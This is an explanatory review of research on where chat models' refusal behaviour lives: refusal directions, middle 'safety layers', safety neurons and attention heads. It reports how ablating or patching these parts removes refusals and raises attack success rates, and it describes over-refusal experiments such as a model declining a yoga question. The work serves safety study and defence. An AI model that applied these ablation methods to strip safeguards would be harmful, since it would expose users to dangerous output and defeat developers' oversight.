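# Chinese research on locating safety neurons, layers and refusal directions in language models, 2024 to 2025

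## How chat models learn to refuse, and the 2024 finding of a single refusal direction

Chat models refuse some requests. For example, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen will usually reply with only a short apology when asked for help with a fraud. In 2024 and 2025 a number of research teams, many of them at Chinese universities and companies, tried to find the parts of a model that produce this behaviour. Some identified a band of layers in the middle of the model, others a small set of neurons or attention heads, and others one or more directions in the space of numbers that the model computes as it reads.

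A developer who knew where a model's refusal mechanism is could protect that part during later training, or strengthen it. Refusal is also easy to break, and a small mechanism separate from the rest of the model would partly explain why.

The usual reference point for this work is a paper from outside China, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, June 2024). It reported that refusal in 13 openly available chat models depends on one direction in each model's activations.

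### From base model to aligned model

A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text. The model's only task at this stage is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and this task does not reward it for refusing requests.

Alignment comes afterwards, commonly in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on instructions paired with good answers. In preference learning, the developer trains it on comparisons between answers, so that it produces more of the kind people prefer. The best-known method of preference learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model on human judgements and uses its scores to train the chat model. Direct preference optimization is an alternative that needs no reward model and uses less compute.

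In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University in Beijing carried out both stages themselves. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then applied direct preference optimization using a set of human preferences about harmlessness. This gave them versions of each model from before and after safety training, which could be compared to see what the training changed.

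Companies align their chat models in different ways. Arditi and colleagues list the Chinese families in their study, Qwen and Yi, as aligned by fine-tuning, and Llama and Gemma as aligned by preference optimization. A result that holds across both groups is unlikely to be a quirk of one training method.

### Layers, heads, neurons and the residual stream

For every token in a text the model keeps a running list of numbers, often several thousand of them. This list is the residual stream. It starts out as a representation of the token alone, and then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical 7-billion-parameter model and 80 in the largest Llama and Qwen models discussed here. Each layer has two blocks, and each block adds its output to the stream:

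new x = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x))

Here x is the stream, and the formula leaves out some rescaling steps. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's numbers into a probability for every possible next token. A refusal becomes visible in these probabilities when an opening such as "I cannot" becomes the likely one.

The attention block moves information between tokens. Each of its attention heads reads from selected earlier tokens and writes information about them into the stream at the current token. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on one token at a time. It expands the stream into a longer list of intermediate numbers, each of which is an MLP neuron. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, in proportion to its activation.

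The outputs of heads and neurons are added together in the residual stream, so researchers can separate out what each one contributes, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing such parts. A direction in the stream is therefore produced by heads and neurons in particular layers. This means two teams can attribute refusal to different objects, such as a direction and a set of neurons, and both be describing the same computation.

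Researchers also use the word "neuron" for different things. Chen and colleagues mean an MLP neuron, and Llama-2 7B has roughly 350,000 of those. Others mean a single entry in a weight matrix, and the same model has almost 7 billion of those. Five percent of neurons is therefore about 20,000 units in the first sense and more than 300 million weights in the second.

### Why finding a component takes two steps

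No one can test every component by hand, let alone every combination, so researchers first rank the candidates with a score that takes little compute. The score might measure how strongly a neuron responds to harmful requests, or how much its activation changed during alignment.

A component can have a high score without contributing to refusal. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bomb" will be far more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, but it may have no influence on whether the model declines. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a later layer can cancel out an earlier layer's output, and they treat scores based on activation size as a first screening.

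The second step is to intervene by changing only that component and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In ablation, researchers silence the component. If refusals stop, the component was necessary for them. In activation patching, they copy in its activations from another run or another model, for instance from an aligned model into its base version. If refusals appear, the component was sufficient to cause them, at least in that setting. A component can be necessary without being sufficient, because it may not produce a refusal on its own. It can also be sufficient without being necessary, because a model may have several components that can each produce refusals, so that removing any one of them changes nothing.

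An early application of this procedure to safety was *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, by Wei, Huang and colleagues at Princeton University (February 2024). They searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama-2 for what they called safety-critical neurons, using "neuron" in the second sense, an individual weight. Their main score estimated how much setting a weight to zero would worsen the model's predictions, once on examples of refusals and once on ordinary instructions. Many weights mattered for both, which makes sense, because refusing a request requires understanding it first. The team kept the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

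When Wei and colleagues removed the roughly 3 percent of weights they had identified as safety-critical, the attack success rate rose from zero to over 90 percent, while accuracy on six general language tasks stayed largely intact. This is good causal evidence that refusal in the two models they tested depends on a small fraction of the weights, but weaker evidence that refusal is located in those weights. The team also froze the safety-critical weights and trained the rest of the model further, but this protected refusal only against small modifications. They suggest that further training may create new pathways around the original mechanism. A component can therefore be necessary for refusal in a finished model even if freezing it doesn't reliably preserve refusal during further training.

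### The single direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for a linear refusal direction, which is simpler than a set of weights. Nina Panickssery, a co-author, had proposed the search in 2023, and Arditi and Obeso had run first experiments on Llama-2 7B that year. The 2024 paper extended the search to 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Six were Chinese (four Qwen and two Yi), and the rest were two Gemma, three Llama-2 and two Llama-3 models.

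The method is difference-in-means, a technique the team took over from earlier interpretability research. For each model they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions as training examples. The harmful ones came from public safety test sets, the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They ran the model on all of them, recorded the residual stream x at a given layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

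r = (1/128) Σ x(harmful) − (1/128) Σ x(harmless)

Suppose, for example, that the residual stream had only two numbers per token, and that there were only two requests of each kind. The harmful requests produce (4, 5) and (6, 7), with a mean of (5, 6). The harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 2). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by 5 gives the direction as a vector of length 1, (0.6, 0.8).

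Multiplying and adding then gives each request a score for how far it lies along that direction. The harmful request at (4, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the other harmful one scores 9.2. The harmless requests score 3.0 and 2.6. Adding r to the harmless request at (1, 3) moves it to (4, 7), which scores 8.0, within the range of the harmful requests. In a real model, the same arithmetic involves thousands of numbers.

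Each layer and position yields its own vector. The researchers considered only the positions after the end of the instruction, where the chat format marks the beginning of the reply, because by then the model has processed the whole request. Llama-3 8B has five such positions and 32 layers, which makes 160 candidates. The researchers tested these on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept only vectors that made the model tend to refuse harmless requests when added and left its responses to harmless requests almost unchanged when removed. From these, they picked the vector whose removal most reduced the tendency to open with a refusal. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a vector that close to the output might only block the word "I".

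The selected vectors came from different depths in different models. The chosen layer was 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B, about a quarter of the way through, and 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, just before the excluded layers. In most of the other models, it was nearer the middle.

In the first of two tests, the team removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer and token position, so that the model could no longer represent it, and gave each model 100 new harmful requests. The models refused nearly all of these requests without the intervention, but removing the direction reduced refusals and increased unsafe answers. The researchers measured refusals by searching for stock phrases, and used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the content was unsafe. They needed both measures because a model that has stopped apologising may be producing nonsense. This test shows that the direction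 is necessary for refusal under the conditions of the experiment.

In the second test, the researchers added the vector at the one layer it came from while the models processed 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too, which showed that the direction is sufficient to cause a refusal. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous. The strength of the effect varied widely between models. On the validation requests, adding the vector made a refusal almost certain in Llama-3 8B but only about as likely as not in Llama-3 70B.

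The team also made the removal permanent by editing the models' weights. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points, so the edit had not simply damaged the model. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that such questions are close to the kind that models refuse.

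The claim that the direction is necessary for refusal needs qualifying for the Llama-2 models, which still refused most harmful requests after its removal when they had their default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, with default system prompts in place, the three Llama-2 models had attack success rates of 22.6, 6.9 and 4.4 percent after the removal, the lowest rate coming from the largest model. The three Qwen models had rates between 78 and 84 percent. Without the system prompt, the Llama-2 rates were between 61 and 80 percent. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but the team's further analysis suggested that the wording alone does not explain the gap.

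It is unclear what the direction represents. The models refuse the harmful requests in the data and answer the harmless ones, and for validation and testing the team dropped the instructions that broke this pattern. The difference between the two averages could therefore encode that a request is harmful, that the model will refuse it, or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that "refusal direction" describes what the vector does and that it may represent "harm" or "danger". They call the paper an existence proof and expect that better ways of extracting such a direction are possible.

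These experiments can't show which layers matter, because they remove the refusal direction from the whole model at once. A smaller analysis of Qwen 1.8B does connect the direction to particular components. The team identified the eight attention heads that contribute most to it. On an ordinary harmful request, these heads attend mainly to the instruction. When the team appended a string known to defeat refusal, the heads attended to that string instead and contributed much less to the direction. The analysis covers only one model and one string, but it is a concrete case of attention heads and a direction being parts of the same mechanism.

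### Dates and debts

The earliest Chinese papers of 2024 were parallel projects to the single-direction paper by Arditi and colleagues, not replies to it. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, a study from Alibaba and Tsinghua by Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), trained simple classifiers on the activations of each layer. It and the Tsinghua neuron paper by Chen and colleagues both appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2024, within about two weeks of the single-direction paper. Zhou and colleagues don't discuss that paper in their related work section, the first version of the neuron paper doesn't list it in its references, and neither team used difference-in-means.

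However, Arditi's team had already posted a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on an online forum, and on 18 June 2024 they added a note that the full paper was available. The idea was public somewhat earlier than the paper's date suggests, and we can't tell from the dates alone whether anyone on the other two teams had seen it.

Both papers came from teams outside China. Wei and colleagues were all at Princeton. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" lists Arditi as independent and the other authors at ETH Zürich, the University of Maryland, Anthropic and MIT. It cites Wei and colleagues as earlier evidence that removing a small part of a model can weaken its safeguards while leaving its abilities in place.

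Later Chinese work cites the single-direction result, mostly in passing. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), which argues that safety depends on a band of middle layers, cites the forum version when discussing over-refusal, which it then uses to locate those layers. The paper that traces safety to attention heads cites Arditi and colleagues as evidence that safety can be traced to a model's representations. Chen and colleagues' study, retitled *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 and still claims that about 5 percent of neurons account for most of the effect.

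*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) and the later papers that report several refusal directions build much more directly on the work of Arditi and colleagues, who had reported one. *Turning the Spell Around* takes the same harmful-minus-harmless vector and adds it to a model to strengthen refusal.

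## The case that refusal depends on a band of middle layers

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from every layer at once, which left open whether a model needs all its layers to refuse or only some of them. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, posted in August 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Li, Yao and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China and partner institutions argue that a narrow band matters most. They claim that a few neighbouring layers are mainly responsible for telling malicious queries from normal ones, and that these layers acquire this role during alignment.

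### The gap between normal and malicious queries

Like Arditi and colleagues, the team read the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The chat format ends every prompt with the same text, so any difference between two prompts' activations at the last token must come from the queries.

Li, Yao and colleagues ran 100 normal and 100 malicious queries through four aligned models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Google's Gemma-2B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. They recorded the last token's vector at each layer. They then compared the angle between the vectors of two normal queries with the angle between those of a normal query and a malicious one, across 500 random pairings.

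The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose that at some layer two normal queries have a similarity of 0.9, or an angle of about 26 degrees. A normal and a malicious query have a similarity of 0.8, or about 37 degrees, so the gap at that layer is 11 degrees. If the model handled malicious queries the same way as normal ones, the gap would stay near zero.

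In all four models, the gap was close to zero in the first few layers, widened quickly over a stretch of later ones, and then levelled off. The team found no such gap in the base versions of the two Llama models and Gemma (Microsoft has not released a base version of Phi-3). Malicious queries differ from normal ones in topic as well as intent, but a base model processes the same topics, so topic alone is unlikely to explain the gap in the aligned versions.

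The team proposes that an aligned model works in three stages, first reading the sentence, then detecting malicious intent, and then analyzing the meaning more fully. The angles alone don't establish this, because they show which layers represent the two kinds of query differently, but not whether refusal depends on those layers.

### Finding the edges of the band

To test for a causal effect, the team multiplied all the weights in a set of consecutive layers by a constant, strengthening or weakening their contribution. Scaling layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B by 1.2 reduced the number of malicious queries the model answered from 29 to 9.

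The team located the edges of the band using over-refusal. An aligned model will sometimes decline to explain how to kill a Python process, because "kill" sounds dangerous. The team collected 721 harmless queries like this and counted how many the model refused. Their first guess at the band was the stretch of layers where the angle gap widens. They then extended the stretch they were strengthening by one layer at a time and counted again. They reasoned that strengthening an added layer should produce more refusals if the layer contributes to safety, and fewer if it doesn't, because it would dilute the effect of the others. They took the point where the count peaked as the upper edge and found the lower edge in the same way. For Phi-3, they weakened the layers instead and looked for the lowest count.

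| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 6 to 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 6 to 14 |
| Gemma-2B | 18 | 6 to 11 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11 to 15 |

"Middle" is a loose description of these ranges, because in the two Llama models the band starts about a fifth of the way through and ends before the halfway point. The band takes up between a sixth and a third of each model's layers, far more of the model than the 3 percent of weights that Wei and colleagues removed.

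In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated both steps on the same four models and reproduced the angle gap but not the exact edges of the band. Nine further sets of malicious queries each produced the same three phases at nearly the same depths. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so the researchers used keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge, which agreed closely with a human rater. Neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama-2. In Phi-3, the lowest count seemed to come at the last layer, far from the published edge at layer 15.

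They also substituted two other sets of harmless but alarming queries from OR-Bench, a public over-refusal test. With these, they found peaks at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama-2, and at 13, 16 and 28 in Llama-3. The peak should not have moved if the band were a fixed property of the model, and several separate peaks are hard to reconcile with a single contiguous band.

This re-test varied only the upper edge of the published range and did not repeat the freezing experiments described below. Li, Su and colleagues allow that a safety region might exist without a precise boundary. That reading fits their results best. Aligned models start to treat malicious queries differently in the early-to-middle layers, but the method cannot support a range as precise as "6 to 12".

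### Freezing the band during further training

Companies often train an aligned model further on their own data, which can weaken refusal even when the data are harmless. As a defence, Li, Yao and colleagues propose Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), which keeps the safety layers' weights fixed and trains the rest of the model.

The harmful rate is the share of malicious queries that the model answers. After training on normal data, it rose by 25.53 percentage points with full fine-tuning and by 3.51 points with the band frozen. After training on "implicit attack" data, which contain no openly harmful material but push the model towards compliance, it rose by 58.03 points with full fine-tuning and by 2.84 points with the band frozen. The models learned their new tasks about as well either way.

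The team tested whether freezing any large part of the model would preserve refusal by limiting how far training can change it. They froze other layers instead, and this did not preserve refusal. Freezing the scattered weights that Wei and colleagues' method identifies as safety-critical protected refusal much less well than freezing the band, which is consistent with Wei and colleagues' own result.

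One plausible reason that freezing whole layers works where freezing scattered weights fails is that scattered freezing leaves other weights in the same layer free to change, so training can use them to get around the frozen ones. Freezing the whole layer prevents this, at least at that depth. If so, the defence doesn't require every weight in the band to be related to safety, or the band's edges to be exact. A band that is off by a layer or two could still cover most of the computation that matters.

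The freezing results are the strongest evidence for safety layers because the intervention had a control and the differences are large. But the results come from four fairly small models and concern damage from further training. They don't show that the frozen layers could produce a refusal without the others.

### Do base models already recognise harmful requests?

Because base models don't show this gap, Li, Yao and colleagues infer that those models don't distinguish malicious queries from normal ones, and that alignment creates the ability to do so. Two months earlier, Zhou and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

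Zhou and colleagues tested base and chat models from five families (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon), with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They, too, took the last token's vector at each layer, but they trained two simple classifiers on it. One was a linear support vector machine, which looks for a flat boundary between two groups of points, and the other was a neural network with 100 neurons. After the model's first layer, the classifiers told malicious from normal inputs with nearly 80 percent accuracy, and within a few more layers accuracy passed 95 percent. The classifiers did about as well on base models as on aligned ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pre-training.

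The two measurements can both be right. For example, suppose a model's vectors have three numbers. The first is 10 or −10 depending on the topic, the second is always 10, and the third is 0 for a normal query and 1 for a malicious one. Two normal queries are 0 degrees apart if they share a topic and 90 degrees apart if they don't, so the average is 45 degrees if half of the pairs share a topic. A normal and a malicious query are about 4 degrees apart on the same topic and 90 on different ones, for an average of 47. The 2-degree gap between the averages would be easy to miss on a plot of real data, but a classifier that uses the third number would be right every time.

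An average angle reveals a difference between two kinds of query only if that difference is large compared with everything else that varies between queries. The base models' flat angle curves therefore show only that any such distinction is a small part of what the models represent. A classifier could still detect it if it is consistent. Alignment may then enlarge a distinction that already exists.

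The classifier result also has a weakness. The malicious inputs came from three published safety test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. The two groups therefore differ in style and subject as well as in harmfulness, and the classifiers could have relied on any of these differences. Zhou and colleagues point out that their classifiers did no better than chance on the embedding, the model's input before any layer has acted on it. But at that stage the last position holds only its own token, with no information about the rest of the query, so the check can't rule out that the classifiers relied on style in later layers. A harder test would be to have the classifiers separate malicious queries from harmless ones that resemble them, such as the question about killing a Python process.

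A base model therefore has information that separates these two sets of inputs, but the experiment doesn't show that this information amounts to an ethical concept or that the model uses it when generating text.

### From recognition to refusal

Zhou and colleagues argue that alignment acts later in the network. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show which words the model would produce if it stopped there. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the early layers gave meaningless results. Between about layers 16 and 24, words with a positive tone appeared for normal inputs and words with a negative tone for malicious ones, and the last layers turned these into the opening of an answer or a refusal. In the base version, both kinds of input led to the same neutral formatting words, such as "answer". On this account, the model learns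 to recognize malicious inputs during pre-training, and alignment connects that recognition to a refusal.

To test the link across models, the team measured how uniform these intermediate guesses are. For each layer, they took the five most likely words for every malicious input, found the five that recurred most across inputs, and averaged the share of inputs in which each appeared. A score of 1 means that every input produced the same five words. Llama-2-13B scored 0.81 and answered none of the malicious requests, while Vicuna-7B scored 0.25 and answered 11 percent. Over the seven models, the correlation between this score and the attack success rate was −0.52 for plain malicious requests and −0.81 for requests disguised to get past the safeguards. With only seven models, the first correlation is weak evidence, and there are clear exceptions, such as an early Mistral model that scored higher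 than Vicuna-7B but answered 39 percent.

The team also used a form of activation patching to replace the last token's vector at one layer, near the end of the 16-to-24 range, with one recorded on harmless requests. The share of malicious requests answered rose from 11 to 79 percent in Vicuna-7B and from 0.2 to 24 percent in Llama-3-8B, but only from 0 to 1.7 percent in Llama-2-7B.

This is causal evidence that the state at that depth affects whether a model refuses. It is weaker evidence that the link between recognition and refusal forms there, because a replacement so late in the network overwrites what the earlier layers computed. Llama-2 mostly kept refusing, so its remaining layers must have recovered the refusal, perhaps from the unaltered tokens earlier in the prompt.

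Both teams point to middle layers, but their ranges for Llama-2-7B don't overlap. Li, Yao and colleagues identify layers 6 to 14, while Zhou and colleagues identify roughly 16 to 24. The simplest explanation is that they measured different steps. The first range would cover the layers where the model starts to distinguish malicious queries from others, and the second the layers where that difference becomes a detectable tendency to refuse.

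### Later models and a use for filtering data

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, put the idea to practical use. The team, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several Chinese universities, wanted to find the examples in ordinary training data that weaken refusal without looking harmful. Their method, LARF, first looks for the single most safety-sensitive layer. It strengthens and weakens one layer at a time by 10 or 20 percent, and counts refusals on a set of harmless but alarming queries:

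sensitivity = (refusals when strengthened − refusals when weakened) / size of the change

The 13th layer scored highest in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the 18th scored highest in Qwen2.5-7B. LARF then computes two average vectors at that layer, one for harmful requests followed by refusals and one for the same requests followed by harmful answers. It rates a training example as more damaging the closer it is to the second average and the further it is from the first.

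LARF's ratings distinguished damaging training examples from safe ones. Before further training, Llama 3.1 answered 3.5 percent of the requests in HarmBench. After training on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca, it answered 18.5 percent. It answered 39 percent after training on the 1,000 examples LARF rated most damaging, and none after training on the 1,000 rated safest. Filtering out the damaging examples had a smaller effect. On another safety test, the attack success rate for Llama 3 after training on code was 22 percent with LARF's filter and 28 percent with random selection. The filter made no difference for Llama 3.1 trained on mathematics.

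LARF gives the safety-layer claim only partial support. The layer it chose in Llama 3, the 13th, is at or just past the upper edge of the published band of 6 to 12, depending on whether the band's numbering starts at zero or one. But the team started its search at the 11th layer because it believed earlier layers lack safety awareness, so it never scaled most of the layers in the band. When the team selected training data using each layer from the 11th to the 31st in turn, the 13th again yielded the most damaging examples. It is therefore a good choice among those layers, but this test also left out the earlier ones.

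*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) also points to deeper layers. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a larger set of simpler features, on a 26-layer model. Safe and unsafe examples barely separated in layers 0 to 6, began to diverge in layers 7 to 14, and separated almost completely in layers 15 to 23. For safety training, features from layer 15 or 20 worked better than features from layer 5 or 10, though combining features from all four layers worked best. The divergence begins at about the depth of the safety layers that Li, Yao and colleagues found in the Llama models, so the two results are partly compatible if the difference starts to form in those layers and reaches its full size in later ones.

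*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) is harder to reconcile with a middle band. In tests of a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model in eight languages, the signals for harmful and harmless inputs were concentrated in the late layers of all three models. Only Llama had peaks in the middle layers, in three of the languages, and its peak for harmful English inputs was at layer 19. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), by contrast, again attributes refusal to blocks in the middle of the network, particularly MLP layers.

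## The case that refusal depends on a few neurons or attention heads

A single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model holds roughly 200 million weights, most of which probably have little to do with refusal. Several teams therefore searched inside the layers for the parts that refusal depends on, and they reached different answers. Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua identified about 5 percent of the MLP neurons, mostly in late layers. A team from Alibaba and several universities identified individual attention heads. Researchers in Singapore identified less than 1 percent of the parameters, mostly in attention blocks, and found that the early layers mattered most.

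### Neurons that change during safety training

Chen and colleagues compared each model before and after its preference training for harmlessness to find the neurons whose activations changed most. This comparison only makes sense if each neuron keeps the same role after training, so the team used (IA)³, a training method that multiplies each MLP activation by a learned factor and leaves the original weights unchanged.

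They gave the earlier version 200 prompts, let it write responses, and ran both versions over the same text. Each neuron's change score is the root mean square of the difference between its two activations, taken over all the response tokens:

change score = √( average of (activation after − activation before)² )

Suppose a neuron's activations on two tokens are 0.3 and 0.9 before safety training, and 0.4 and 0.2 after it. The differences are 0.1 and −0.7, and their squares are 0.01 and 0.49. The squares average 0.25, and the neuron's score is the square root of that average, 0.5. In Llama-2 7B, only 876 of about 340,000 neurons scored above 0.1.

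To test whether the high-scoring neurons affect safety, the team adapted activation patching. The usual version measures the effect on only the next token, which is too little text to judge whether a response is safe. In dynamic activation patching, the researchers run the safety-trained model on the text so far, copy the chosen neurons' activations into the earlier model, and use that model to generate one token. They add the token to the text and repeat until the response is complete. A separate model then scores the response, with lower scores meaning safer.

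Chen and colleagues report that patching the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons recovers over 90 percent of the safety-trained model's performance. Those neurons make up 5.7 percent of the MLP neurons in Llama-2, 4.4 percent in Mistral and 2.9 percent in Gemma. The table, based on the average cost scores in the paper's June 2024 version, shows the share of the improvement from safety training that patching recovered on four sets of harmful prompts.

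| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

"Over 90 percent" is therefore closer to the best case than the typical one, but even the lowest figure is large for so few neurons. Random neurons had no effect, even though the team drew the same number from each layer. The effect also shrank quickly for sets of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking. When the team repeated the training with five random seeds, the sets of neurons overlapped by more than 95 percent.

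This is good evidence that the neurons are sufficient to make a less safe model safer, but not that they are necessary, because the team didn't remove them from a safe model. The search also couldn't have found attention heads, since the training changed only the MLP blocks. Chen and colleagues note that companies usually train all of a model's weights, which might give a different result, and that the method needs an aligned model to copy from. They also don't know how the neurons produce their effect. The words that the top neurons in Llama-2 promote have no obvious link to safety. One neuron promotes food words, another conjunctions and another closing brackets.

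According to a third-party summary, the 2025 revision of the study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, added a fourth model, Qwen2.5-3B, in which patching recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain.

### The alignment tax and a detector

Safety training often makes a model less helpful, and training for helpfulness can make it less safe, a trade-off researchers call the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues looked for its cause by repeating their neuron search on models trained with seven sets of preferences, covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction. In Llama-2, the neuron rankings for safety and helpfulness were highly correlated, while the other rankings were much less similar to these two.

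The team then took the roughly 15,000 neurons shared by safety and helpfulness and copied their activations from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one. In Llama-2, the helpfulness score rose by 9.3 points, but the cost score rose by 9.7, so the model became less safe. Copying in the other direction lowered the cost score by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern, with smaller changes in Gemma. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety and helpfulness need different activations from the same neurons.

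The experiment supports this account for models trained towards one goal at a time. The conflict may still be avoidable, because training a model on both goals together might produce activations that serve both reasonably well.

Chen and colleagues also used safety neurons to predict harmful responses before the model writes them. They trained a simple classifier on one set of prompts, using the activations of 1,500 neurons at the last token of each prompt. Its accuracy on four other sets averaged 79.4 percent, though the summary of the revision gives 76.2 percent. A detector that is wrong about one time in five is a weak safeguard on its own, but refusing whenever it predicted harm made the remaining responses safer on average.

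### Silencing one attention head

Llama-2 7B has only 1,024 attention heads, so researchers can test each of them. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Safety Head Important Score (Ships). Zhou and Yu also led the earlier study that placed the link between recognition and refusal at about layers 16 to 24.

Ships measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the team silences one head. If p is a token's probability in the intact model and q its probability without the head, then

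Ships = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if nothing changes. Suppose a model opens with "I cannot" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1, and silencing a head makes both probabilities 0.5. The score is then about 0.37. It would be the same if the second opening were "Sorry", even though the model would be just as likely to refuse as before. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that a departure from the usual wording probably means the model has become more likely to answer, but a behavioural test is still needed to confirm this when the score is high.

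In that test, silencing the highest-scoring head raised the average attack success rate of Llama-2-7b-chat from 4 to 64 percent over three sets of harmful queries. In Vicuna-7B, the rate rose from 27 to 55 percent. One head holds about 0.006 percent of the model's parameters. However, this version of Ships scores heads separately for each query, so the 64 percent figure doesn't show that the same head matters for every query.

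A second version of the score covers a whole dataset. The team collected the final layer's activations for all the harmful queries, extracted the main directions in which they vary, and measured how much those directions rotate when a head is silenced. Silencing the top-scoring head gave an attack success rate of 72 percent, which is better evidence that the head matters across queries. A search procedure called Sahara then built up groups of heads, and silencing a group weakened refusal further.

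What a head attends to seems to matter more for refusal than the strength of its output. Making a head attend equally to all earlier tokens weakened refusal more than shrinking its output did. Zhou and colleagues infer that these heads extract safety-related features from the request. This fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that the heads contributing most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B normally attend to the instruction.

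### A search across attention and MLP blocks

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and two universities in Singapore searched both attention and feed-forward blocks for safety neurons. They use "neuron" for a row or column of a weight matrix, which is much bigger than the single weights that Wei and colleagues removed. Unlike the neurons in the Tsinghua study, theirs can belong to an attention block.

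For each neuron and each harmful query, they estimated how far the layer's output vector would move if the neuron were removed. They kept the neurons whose scores exceeded a threshold on every query. Because the method does not compare harmful queries with harmless ones, it could also select neurons that the model needs for all text.

Deactivating about 0.5 percent of the neurons raised the average attack success rate from 4.2 to 87.2 percent in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 19.0 to 82.8 percent in Llama-3-8B and from 36.7 to 86.5 percent in Mistral-7B. Deactivating the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it by no more than 3 points. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by only 1 to 3 points on average, so the rise was not due to a general loss of ability.

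Zhao and colleagues also found that safety neurons differ between languages. Among English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, any two languages typically shared less than 30 percent of their safety neurons. This could help explain why safety training in English transfers poorly to other languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports a very small set of neurons that regulates safety across languages. The two findings are compatible, because languages with low overlap can still share a small set of neurons.

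The team also used the neurons to strengthen refusal, with a method called SN-Tune that trains only the safety neurons, on 50 examples of refusals. It reduced the average attack success rate of Llama-3-8B from 65.5 to 2.0 percent over direct requests and three kinds of attack, without lowering its general scores. Protecting refusal during later training was harder. After training on mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 41 percent of harmful requests, or 38 percent if SN-Tune had come first. A variant that strengthens only the safety neurons not needed for general text reduced this to 26 percent. Zhao and colleagues say there were too few such neurons to reduce it further, which suggests that many of their safety neurons have other uses too.

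Other researchers restore a model's safety after fine-tuning has damaged it. *NLSR* (Neuron-Level Safety Realignment) does this without more training by comparing safety-critical neurons before and after fine-tuning. *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection* (2025) combines the search for safety neurons with the search for safety layers.

### Why the locations differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the teams examined different components. Chen and colleagues searched only MLP neurons and Zhou and colleagues only attention heads, so neither study shows which kind of component matters more. Zhao and colleagues compared the two and found 77 percent of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety neurons in attention. They suggest that recognising a threat depends mainly on understanding the request, which they attribute to attention.

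The choice of test probably also affects which layers appear important. Chen and colleagues found most of their neurons in the late layers of Llama-2 and Mistral. When they copied activations from the safety-trained model, they also copied the results of its computation in earlier layers, so a late neuron could deliver a decision made elsewhere. Copying would therefore tend to favour late components. Deactivating neurons would tend to favour early ones, because damage in an early layer affects every layer after it.

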